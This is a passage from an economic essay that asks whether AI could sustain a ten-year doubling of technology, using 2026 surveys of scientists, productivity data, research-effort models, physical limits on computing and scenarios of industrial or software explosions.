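| 30 | 16% | 4.1 | 7.9 |

The first decade comes fairly close to a doubling, but the third brings a rise of only about 40%, even though neither industry has slowed down. Fast fields could therefore produce one impressive decade but not sustain the pace.

Two things could offset this. New products may attract spending, as smartphones did, and keep the fast industries' share from falling so far. More importantly, progress in one field can speed up another. Better software can run a robotic laboratory, and cheaper sensors can make experiments more informative. Bazzichi and colleagues cite two models with different results on how much this helps. In an older one by Aghion and colleagues, the sectors hardest to improve limit growth even if AI can generate ideas. Davidson and colleagues (2026) model fields that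 build on one another's inventions, and find that growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

Fast fields will therefore matter most if they produce better tools for the slow ones. A mathematical proof with no use outside mathematics adds almost nothing to the technology level, but a cheap robot that can run most biology experiments would raise the limit in medicine, farming and materials at once.

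## Checking the estimate against AI's measured effects on research

Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI has increased scientists' research effort by perhaps a fifth. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI and relies on scientists' own estimates. But doubling technological discoveries every ten years would require about ten times today's effort at the start and more every year after that, so even large errors in the surveys would not close the gap.

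### What scientists report

In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published the broadest study so far. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, analysed about 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models, and listed 2,690 specialised AI models for science. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. Respondents reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), the average covers only people who reported a net saving, so the figure for all scientists is probably lower.

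Testing has not kept up with the extra thinking. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. These answers fit the weak-link case, in which a shortage of experiments soon limits the gains from extra thinking.

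A longer queue has some value because a laboratory with more ideas can choose better ones to test, but that depends on how good the ideas are. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the team had not examined the ideas' quality, although he thinks many are worth considering.

In November, OpenAI released its own study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which used software to sort more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists by task. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of requests, scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. Requests for the AI to carry out a whole research project without human help made up only 0.4% of messages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI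 to Speed Discovery* (2026).

The team also surveyed 251 of these scientists, who estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight kinds of work. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, gives 2.83 times as long for programming and 1.35 times for administration.

Almost all respondents (98%) expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but many expect only a modest gain. They were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and the 98% includes everyone who expected it even slightly sooner. Half expected it to take four to seven years, which is 1.4 to 2.5 times the usual pace. A ten-year doubling needs 5.5 times the usual pace, which would bring the discovery in less than two years. Only 21.6% expected it within three years, so at most that share predicted anything close to the necessary pace.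 Mathematicians and statisticians were the most optimistic, with 31% expecting the discovery within three years, compared with 10% of engineers.

### What the surveys cannot show

Scientists who estimate how many hours AI saves them have to imagine the same week without it. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville thinks that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026).

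Both samples probably contain too many AI enthusiasts. OpenAI's participants had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI. Google's team recruited scientists through online panels, which may also have attracted frequent users. To protect privacy, nobody read the messages of OpenAI's participants, so nobody could check whether the software had sorted them correctly. Records from one company's products also provide little information about what scientists do with other tools or at the laboratory bench.

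Above all, neither study measured discoveries. Anthropic's randomised trial with social scientists came closer, and it found more new projects but no more papers.

### From hours saved to a doubling time

Suppose we take the Google survey at face value and assume that every researcher works 45 hours a week, AI saves seven of those hours, and all seven go back into research. Work that used to take 45 hours now takes 38, so researchers get 45 ÷ 38, or about 1.18, times as much done in a full week. With λ at 0.75, technology grows 1.18^0.75, or about 1.13, times as fast. That raises growth from 1.25% to about 1.4% a year and shortens the doubling time from about 55 years to 49.

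The doubling takes 49 years if growth stays at the higher rate, but about 52 years if we include the fishing-out effect. In the table, we include this effect throughout and assume that research effort keeps growing by its usual 4% a year.

| Effect of AI on a researcher's week | Research effort (without AI = 1) | Growth of technology at first | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.25% | 55 |
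| Saves seven hours, but checking takes a quarter of them | 1.13 | 1.4% | 53 |
| Saves seven hours | 1.18 | 1.4% | 52 |
| Moves seven hours from other duties into research | 1.42 | 1.6% | 49 |
| Makes all research 1.9 times as fast | 1.9 | 2.0% | 43 |
| Saves 40.4 hours | 9.8 | 6.9% | 19 |

AI would have to save about 40 of the 45 hours to reach the pace of a ten-year doubling. If the saving then never grew, the doubling would still take 19 years, because effort has to rise by 25% a year to hold that pace.

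The 1.18 could be too low. If research takes up only 37% of the working week, as Anthropic's task list suggests, moving seven hours into it from other duties would raise research time 1.42-fold. Measuring time saved also leaves out work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as working out most of AlphaFold's protein structures. Agents that run on their own barely appear in the OpenAI messages, yet OpenAI's own research staff get about three days of agent work for each day of their own.

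It could just as well be too high. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. In the OpenAI survey, the most common difficulty, named by 45.4%, was the time needed to check and correct answers. If the seven hours do not already subtract checking time, the real gain is smaller.

Some of the extra output may also be worth little. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that scientists who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but the new manuscripts tended to be more complex and weaker. A separate audit of medical papers found one invented reference for every 277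 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. Each error probably does little damage, but together they give other scientists more to check.

An increase of 1.1-fold to 1.4-fold seems a fair reading of this evidence. This is mostly below the range of 1.35-fold to 2-fold in Anthropic's scenario where researchers make full use of current AI.

The survey also provides a rough check on the earlier estimate of AI's supply. If all ten million researchers gained 18%, AI would be adding the work of 1.8 million people. The central estimate was 200,000, with a plausible range up to 2 million, though it counts work done by agents, whereas the survey figure counts help given to people. If the survey figure is right, technology would double in about eight years instead of 11, assuming that AI can do every kind of research and its effort grows as fast as chip sales. The 15-year estimate would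 hardly change, because the limit in that case is a shortage of laboratories.

### Whether AI narrows research

Extra research effort could produce less progress than the formula predicts if AI draws scientists towards the same topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this in 41.3 million natural science papers. Compared with scientists who did not use AI, those who did published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied and a 22% fall in scientists' engagement with one another's work.

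The threefold difference in papers is a poor estimate of how much AI raises a scientist's output, because ambitious and well-funded people may be the first to adopt new tools. Much of the data also comes from before ChatGPT. The narrowing of research topics, at 4.63%, looks real but small. If progress fell by the same percentage, about 6% more research effort would make up for it. The loss could be bigger if the abandoned topics included the ones that would have opened new fields.

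Scientists' own reports are mixed. Gamble notes that about half of respondents to the Google survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. The OpenAI study found that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. In about 23% of the messages about research ideas, they asked it to suggest questions, and in 36% to improve an idea they already had. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, warns that such use could lead many people to the same fashionable topics.

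This may be a problem mainly with moderately capable AI. The economist Joshua Gans models AI as a tool that fills gaps between things scientists already know. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise the result, weak or moderate AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists choose incremental projects. They take on projects further from existing knowledge only when AI can bridge wide gaps. Modest AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find, but very capable AI can slow it, because scientists spread out so far that knowledge becomes sparse.

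In Bazzichi and colleagues' own model, the order is the opposite, with AI encouraging radical work at first and safer work once competition becomes intense. Gans's main models leave out most of that competition, so they may suit universities better, while Bazzichi and colleagues' model describes companies. Neither approach gives a reason to assume that superintelligence would affect the choice of projects the way today's AI does.

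### Whether AI produces more important work

The strongest evidence in AI's favour comes from research that also uses supercomputers. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, analysed more than five million papers published between 2000 and 2024. They counted a paper as novel if it introduced a term that later papers reused. After adjusting for the authors' institutions and earlier citations, they estimated that a paper had about a 5% chance of being novel if it used neither AI nor supercomputers, and a 16% chance if it used both. The increase was much smaller for papers that used only one. In biochemistry and genetics, 5% of papers that used both were among the most cited 1%.

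A threefold rise in novelty would be a major change if AI had caused it and it spread to all of science. Bianchini and colleagues say they cannot establish the cause, since better researchers and richer institutions may get access first. Just under 1% of all papers in 2024 acknowledged using a supercomputer, and about 16% of those used AI. Roughly one paper in 600 therefore combined the two, too few to have much effect on the total.

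Other studies find that AI is better at combining ideas than at introducing them. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top 10% for unusual combinations of knowledge, but the gain in new concepts and vocabulary was smaller. Papers using AI were also cited more.

An unusual mixture of sources is not a reliable sign of a breakthrough. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), a study of 41 million papers, found that papers with such mixtures tended to be less disruptive, meaning that later authors kept citing the older work alongside them. A paper's disruption score also usually fell when revisions added more varied references. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) found a similar pattern using language models to measure how far apart the combined fields were. A typical paper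 of this kind applies an established idea in a new area. Such work can be very useful and may raise the technology level more than an idea that overturns a theory, but it does not show that AI is opening new fields.

There is one sign of a change since ChatGPT. In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) compared papers by the same authors in the same fields. Before 2023, papers with more AI-assisted writing were about as disruptive as others or slightly less so. After 2023 they were more disruptive, even though they seemed to draw on a narrower range of knowledge. This result is tentative because the newer papers have had little time to collect citations, and AI may also change which references authors include.

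AI might be making some research more valuable, but nobody has found a gain across science close to the 5.5-fold rise in the rate of progress that a ten-year doubling requires.

### What productivity statistics can settle

The official figures show no acceleration in technology. US total factor productivity (TFP) grew 0.8% in 2025, the latest full year, slightly below its long-run average. Output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the 12 years before. But this measure also rises when companies give each worker more machinery, and about half of the period since 2019 came before ChatGPT's release.

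These figures cannot show how AI has affected research, for two reasons. The first is that discoveries take a long time to reach full use, so those made with AI in 2026 may not have their full effect until the 2040s, unless AI also shortens the delay.

The other is that the expected effect is tiny. Saving seven hours a week would eventually add less than 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth, whereas growth in output per hour rose by more than four points between 2022 and 2024. If TFP growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 points in a given year, even a ten-year average is uncertain by about one point in either direction. Economists could not distinguish AI's contribution from this variation.

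A ten-year doubling would be much easier to see, because growth of 6.9% a year is so far outside the normal range that two or three years of it would be hard to mistake for chance. The statistics therefore rule out a doubling already under way, but they would give very late warning of a future one.

### Signs of a real approach

The table lists earlier signs as well as the final one. The thresholds for hours saved, laboratories and performance come from the calculations above, and the others are rougher judgements.

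| Sign | Latest figure | Threshold | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time AI saves researchers | About 7 hours of a 45-hour week | 40 hours, after checking | People count drafts and analyses that nobody needed |
| Backlog of untested ideas | Growing for 41% of scientists, shrinking for 25% | Shrinking for more scientists than it is growing for, two years in a row | Scientists discard ideas, or budget cuts leave them with fewer |
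| Useful laboratory capacity | No good measure; total research effort has grown about 4% a year | Growth of 25% a year for three years, and nearer 50% for a doubling within ten years | Robots repeat cheap experiments that teach little |
| AI-discovered drugs that pass Phase II trials | 4 of 10 | 58%, twice the industry average, among at least 100 drugs | Companies test safer variants of existing drugs |
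| Major discoveries, as judged by experts who don't know the dates | No regular count | Five times as many a year as in the early 2020s, for five years | AI solves a stock of old problems all at once |
| Performance measures, such as crop yield from fixed inputs | About 1.5% a year for US crop yields per acre | 5.5 times the old rate for five years, averaged across fields by spending | A few fast fields improve while the rest stay the same |
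| US TFP growth | 0.8% in 2025 | A five-year average of 3% as a warning, and 6.9% for the doubling itself | The economy recovers from a recession, or AI cuts office costs once |

None of the signs with a usable figure is near its threshold. Time savings could change within a year or two, since they depend mostly on better models and wider use. Drug trials and field performance would take longer, and TFP would probably change last. TFP growth averaging 3% over five years would be worth taking seriously, because chance alone would rarely move the average that far from 1.25%. But AI doing ordinary office work could also raise TFP growth, so the rise would be convincing only if performance in many fields had started improving faster first.

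Laboratory capacity is probably the most useful early sign, because the 15-year estimate depends on it and funders could start measuring it now. They could count completed experiments that answer a question scientists registered in advance, with thousands of near-identical runs counting as one. If AI saved researchers 20 hours a week but this count grew by only 4% a year, most of the ideas from that extra time would be added to the backlog.

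## Judging how long the doubling could last

If laboratories grow quickly enough, AI could double the technology level in about 15 years. The next doubling would be harder because the first would use up many of the easier discoveries, and the same amount of research would then bring less than a fifth as much growth. If technology doubled at the ten-year pace and research effort then stopped growing, the second doubling would take 26 years and the third about 136.

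### The test for keeping the pace

Research effort first has to rise 9.8-fold to reach the ten-year pace. According to the idea production function with the main values of λ and β, it then has to keep rising in proportion to A^3.2 to maintain that pace, so each doubling of technology takes about 9.2 times as much effort as the one before. Over five doublings, or fifty years, effort grows about 65,000-fold on top of the initial jump. It reaches roughly 640,000 times today's level, or the work of more than six trillion researchers.

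A ten-year doubling can therefore last only while research effort keeps growing about ninefold a decade, or 25% a year. This test depends only on the ratio of β to λ. If research productivity halves every 26 years instead of every 13, effort must grow 4.3-fold a decade instead of 9.2-fold, and five doublings still multiply it by about 1,450.

### When computing can no longer outgrow the economy

AI currently passes the test easily. The computing power of AI chips sold annually is growing about 2.5-fold a year, which multiplies it ninefold in about two and a half years.

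That growth cannot last, because much of it comes from higher spending. Better chips account for about 1.5-fold of the 2.5-fold yearly growth, so spending must be rising by around two thirds a year, which would multiply it 165-fold in a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs, probably within ten years. Ten years of growth at the current rate is about 9,500-fold, so a decade is a reasonable guess for how long it could continue.

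After that, spending on research computing could grow only about as fast as the economy. For a rough calculation, suppose machinery and buildings earn a third of all income and grow in step with output. Doubling the technology level then makes the economy about 2.8 times as large. A research budget that keeps its share of the economy also grows 2.8-fold, but research must grow 9.2-fold to meet the test. The remaining factor of 3.3 per decade has to come from better chips and software, which must make each dollar buy 12.5% more research every year.

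The table shows when technology would double in four cases. In each, AI starts out doing the work of 200,000 researchers, its effort grows 2.5-fold a year for ten years, and it can do every kind of research.

| Growth of AI research effort after the first ten years | First doubling (year) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still 2.5-fold a year | 11 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| With the economy, plus 12.5% more research per dollar each year | 11 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
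| With the economy only | 11 | 19 | 37 | 80 |
| None | 11 | 26 | 103 | 510 |

Only the second case settles into a doubling every ten years. In the third case, AI fails the test as soon as the boom ends, but technology is advancing so fast by then that the second doubling still takes only eight years. The slowdown becomes obvious during the third doubling.

Spare computing power could delay the failure. If research agents use about 2% of the world's AI chips, as guessed earlier, raising that share to 40% would multiply research effort by 20. If developers released this reserve gradually, it could make up the missing 12.5% a year for about 25 years. But they could do this only once, and competing companies would probably use the reserve much sooner.

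Laboratories are a harder problem. If extra thinking cannot make up for scarce experiments (σ of 0.5, with 30% of research physical), then even with unlimited AI, two doublings require about 250 times today's laboratory capacity. The economy would be eight times as large by then, so if research kept its share of spending, each experiment would have to become about 30 times cheaper. Five doublings would require experiments to become about 1,000 times cheaper. The cost of reading a genome has fallen by more than that since 2001, but the cost of a clinical trial has not fallen. Two doublings therefore look possible with a determined effort to automate laboratories, while five would require the cost of nearly every kind of experiment to fall about as much as the cost of gene sequencing has.

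### Physical limits on computing and energy

Today's chips are far from the limits of physics. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that chips made the standard way could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than they were in 2023. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in 13 years, and newer chips have already made some of that gain.

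A different kind of chip could go further. Landauer's limit is the least energy physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) calculates that a chip close to this limit would be more than a million times as efficient as today's. The note, which Forethought calls rough, also estimates how far software and chip production could grow. We can convert each estimate into doublings of technology by counting one doubling for every factor of 9.2.

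| Source of extra research effort | Room left | Doublings it could support |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips of the present kind | 200-fold | 2.4 |
| Chips close to Landauer's limit (includes the row above) | 1 million-fold | 6.2 |
| Better software | 1 trillion-fold | 12.5 |
| More chips, running on sunlight that reaches the Earth | 300,000-fold | 5.7 |
| More chips, running on solar power from space | A further 1 billion-fold | 9.3 |

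AI would have to grow about 440-fold from its present level to reach the ten-year pace, which would use up 2.7 of these doublings.

The software figure is the least certain. It starts from the amount of computation a human brain does while a person grows up, which is perhaps 100,000 times less than a future AI model may need for its training. Forethought then adds a large allowance for ways software could learn better than a brain. But the estimate is for training, and research effort depends more on the computation needed to run a finished model. MacAskill and Moorhouse reckon that halving this takes about a fourfold gain in training efficiency. A trillion-fold gain in training efficiency would then reduce the computation needed to run AI researchers by a factor of only a million, enough for 6.2 doublings instead of 12.5.

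The energy figure is also extreme, because it assumes that people capture 3,000 times as much energy as the world now uses, nearly a third of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold. If energy use rose only 100-fold, with the same increase in AI's share, the extra chips would support 4.2 doublings. Adding the 2.4 from more efficient chips and subtracting the 2.7 leaves nearly four doublings, even without progress in software. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to end a ten-year doubling in its first few decades. The cost of computing and the shortage of experiments would probably end it sooner.

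Besides the wait for experiments, Genewein and colleagues list limits that more computing would not remove. Building things takes time and energy however clever the design, and imprecise measurements limit what anyone can predict.

### Whether useful discoveries run out

Many individual technologies have a performance ceiling. A solar panel that turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity can double its efficiency at most twice, and a treatment that already cures 60% of patients can't double its success rate. Once a technology reaches its ceiling, progress has to come from lower costs or from something new.

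According to *Making AI Inevitable*, Kurzweil argues that exponential growth never levels off because new technologies keep arriving. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off, but its successor builds on it and rises more steeply.

Research productivity across the American economy fell even as new technologies replaced exhausted ones, so the value of β used here already reflects decades of new fields. To sustain a faster pace, AI would have to open up new fields more often than people did, or find richer ones.

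If AI halved β from 2.4 to 1.2, each doubling would need about three times as much effort as the last instead of 9.2 times, and five doublings would multiply effort by 256 instead of 65,000. If β fell to about 1.1, a research budget that grew with the economy would be enough to keep technology doubling every ten years.

Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier" that may keep AI from doing this. Current AI learns mostly from concepts that people have already formed, so it may be much better at combining those concepts than at inventing new ones. They doubt that a modern AI model trained only on science from before Newton could have arrived at general relativity. If they are right, AI could exhaust the existing fields faster than it opens new ones, and β would rise. The barrier is still a hypothesis, and it rests on a philosophical argument that computation cannot discover basic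 new concepts without someone who experiences the world and connects it to symbols.

The formula assumes that discoveries get steadily harder to make but never run out. Nobody knows whether that is true. If the number of useful discoveries is finite, the effort needed for each doubling would start to rise more than 9.2-fold as few remained.

### Thorstad's case and the reply from automated research

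In 1904 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal mining to argue that technological progress keeps accelerating. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, he predicted five years later that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 a well-known model of population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this population prediction as a warning. Population had been growing faster and faster, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

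In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than any human. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. He also expects ideas to become harder to find, a single bottleneck to slow the whole process, and shortages of energy and materials to limit further improvement.

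Thorstad's most important point for a ten-year doubling is that the fishing-out effect belongs to "problems, not agents". AI may be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but it still has to search among the discoveries that remain. He adds that even a mild increase in difficulty becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds, as the factor of 9.2 does.

His last argument is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. He cites a study which found that exponential growth in computing had brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. In chess ratings, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

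Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder as a field matures, but think this may be only a minor obstacle for AI research. A company could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware.

By the test above, a 20-fold increase would support a ten-year doubling for about 13 years. A company can move its computing from other work to research only once, so after that the world needs more chips or research that takes less computing. Genewein and colleagues' argument is stronger than Thorstad's while effective computing keeps growing about tenfold a year, because each year adds enough effort for another doubling. But they don't expect that pace to last forever, because obstacles usually turn such growth into an S-curve. They also say that research in a field probably slows down eventually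 because it needs too many resources, and Thorstad's argument becomes stronger once that happens.

So the disagreement is about when progress will slow. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post, argues that it will slow near the present level of human knowledge, because AI will run short of data and has to test its ideas in the real world. A commenter also expected an S-curve, but one that levels off far above human ability. Results in mathematics support the commenter, since AI has now proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. The post's argument remains much more plausible for sciences that depend on slow experiments.

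Thorstad argues against the idea of accelerating growth, so his paper is also not really an argument against a ten-year doubling, which requires a fast but constant growth rate of 7.2% a year. He draws this distinction himself in a discussion below Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper. Jaime Sevilla replied there that standard economic models do predict accelerating growth, even when ideas get harder to find, if AI can do most work and the economy can use its output to make more AI workers.

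### Robots that build factories

Sevilla's second condition matters because the test requires more laboratories and chip factories as well as more thinking. If these laboratories and factories have to grow ninefold a decade, they must double about every three years. The whole economy takes around 25 years to double at today's growth rates, partly because each new factory needs workers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robots would remove this limit by building factories that make more robots, a process they call an industrial explosion. In one example, an automated factory can produce another in two years, and three quarters of the factories are always building new ones. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years, just fast enough to pass the test. They also consider a $100,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces $250,000 worth of labour a year. Even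 after running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast industry could grow, using official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. If robots and AI did all the work, with no new technology, physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. Growth would start more slowly because there are few robots today. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

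These figures assume AI that can do any job a person can, including manual ones. They also measure output rather than the level of technology. A world that built twice as many identical factories every year would have the same technology throughout. An industrial explosion would therefore help a technology doubling only if some of the new factories produced laboratories, instruments and chips for research. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise economic growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not. The economy could double every year or two while technology took much longer to double.

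Robots would also raise the physical limits without removing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as the world uses now. If energy use doubled every three years or so, it would reach that level in about 21 years. The panels would need around 20 billion tons of copper, three times the known and estimated deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better mining or substitute materials to solve this. Binder thinks oil is the only resource that would truly run short. These are good reasons to think material shortages would not prevent the first few doublings, but robots still could not speed up experiments that require waiting for a mouse to age.

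### A burst followed by a plateau

A ten-year doubling could also fail because progress is too fast at first. AI might improve itself so quickly that technology advances very rapidly for a few years and then slows sharply.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* considers three kinds of feedback that could sustain an acceleration in AI. It estimates a chance of about 50% that better software could do so alone, about 65% for better chip designs, and 80% for AI and robots that produce more chips. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, expect a software-driven burst to fizzle out eventually, but think there is about a 60% chance that it would first compress more than three years of AI progress. These estimates cover only AI, rather than technology in general. And as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)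 points out, we can't infer how fast anything will grow from the existence of a feedback loop.

A simple example shows what a burst could do to technology. Suppose research effort jumps 10,000-fold overnight and then stays constant:

| Years after the jump | Technology level after a burst | Technology level with a steady ten-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 30 | 17 | 8 |
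| 50 | 21 | 32 |

Technology doubles twice in the first year. After 33 years it is growing more slowly than it does today, even though the world is doing 10,000 times as much research. The steady path overtakes the burst after about 43 years. A real burst would be less sudden because experiments take time, but growth would still be fast early on and slow later.

The burst would still be better for most people, since they would have far more advanced technology for four decades. But anyone who judged the trend during the first few years would badly overestimate how long it could last. A few years of very fast growth would show that AI had reached a pace of doubling every ten years, but would be little evidence of whether it could sustain that pace.

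### Why a steady pace is a narrow path

Growth in these models tends either to fade or to explode. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), the outcome depends on two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. If together they outweigh the diminishing returns to research, growth becomes explosive. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years.

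The earlier calculation about the economy shows how narrow the gap is. When a third of all income goes to machines, doubling technology makes the economy 2.8 times as large, which is too little to pay for the next doubling at the same pace. If automation raised the machines' share to about 69%, the economy would become 9.2 times as large, which is exactly enough. With a higher share, each doubling would come faster than the last. Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast scenarios fall on either side of a similar dividing line. Even in an economy exactly on the line, there is no particular reason technology would double every ten years rather than every four or every thirty.

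Something outside the feedback would therefore have to set the pace, most likely a weak link that grows at a steady rate. If laboratories are the scarcest input and grow by 25% a year, technology doubles every ten years however much thinking AI can do. At 15% it takes about 16 years, and at 50% about five and a half. But a weak link rarely stays the same for decades. The scarcer laboratories become, the more companies can earn by automating them, so growth in laboratory capacity would probably speed up until something else ran short.

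Regulation could also slow the pace, but its effect depends on the kind of rule. A requirement that every drug spend ten years in trials delays each drug by ten years, but once the first ones have come through, new drugs arrive as fast as companies can develop them. A limit on how many trials can run at once has a lasting effect, because the rate of new drugs can't grow beyond what those trials can test.

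Governments could also set the pace, for example by limiting growth in the computing power used for research to 25% a year. They would not need to know β exactly, because they could watch how fast technology was improving and adjust the limit. Under a permanent ceiling on computing, however, progress would fade as discoveries became harder.

Any such agreement would be difficult to maintain. Genewein and colleagues say AI might be slowed deliberately, but warn that economic pressure and international rivalry may override the effort. Binder makes the same point about robots. A country that held back while its rival's output doubled every year would face an economy four times its size after two years. Limits on chips may be easier to enforce than limits on robots, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But a limit that held technology to one doubling every ten years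 would have to last for decades, and breaking it would become more profitable each year.
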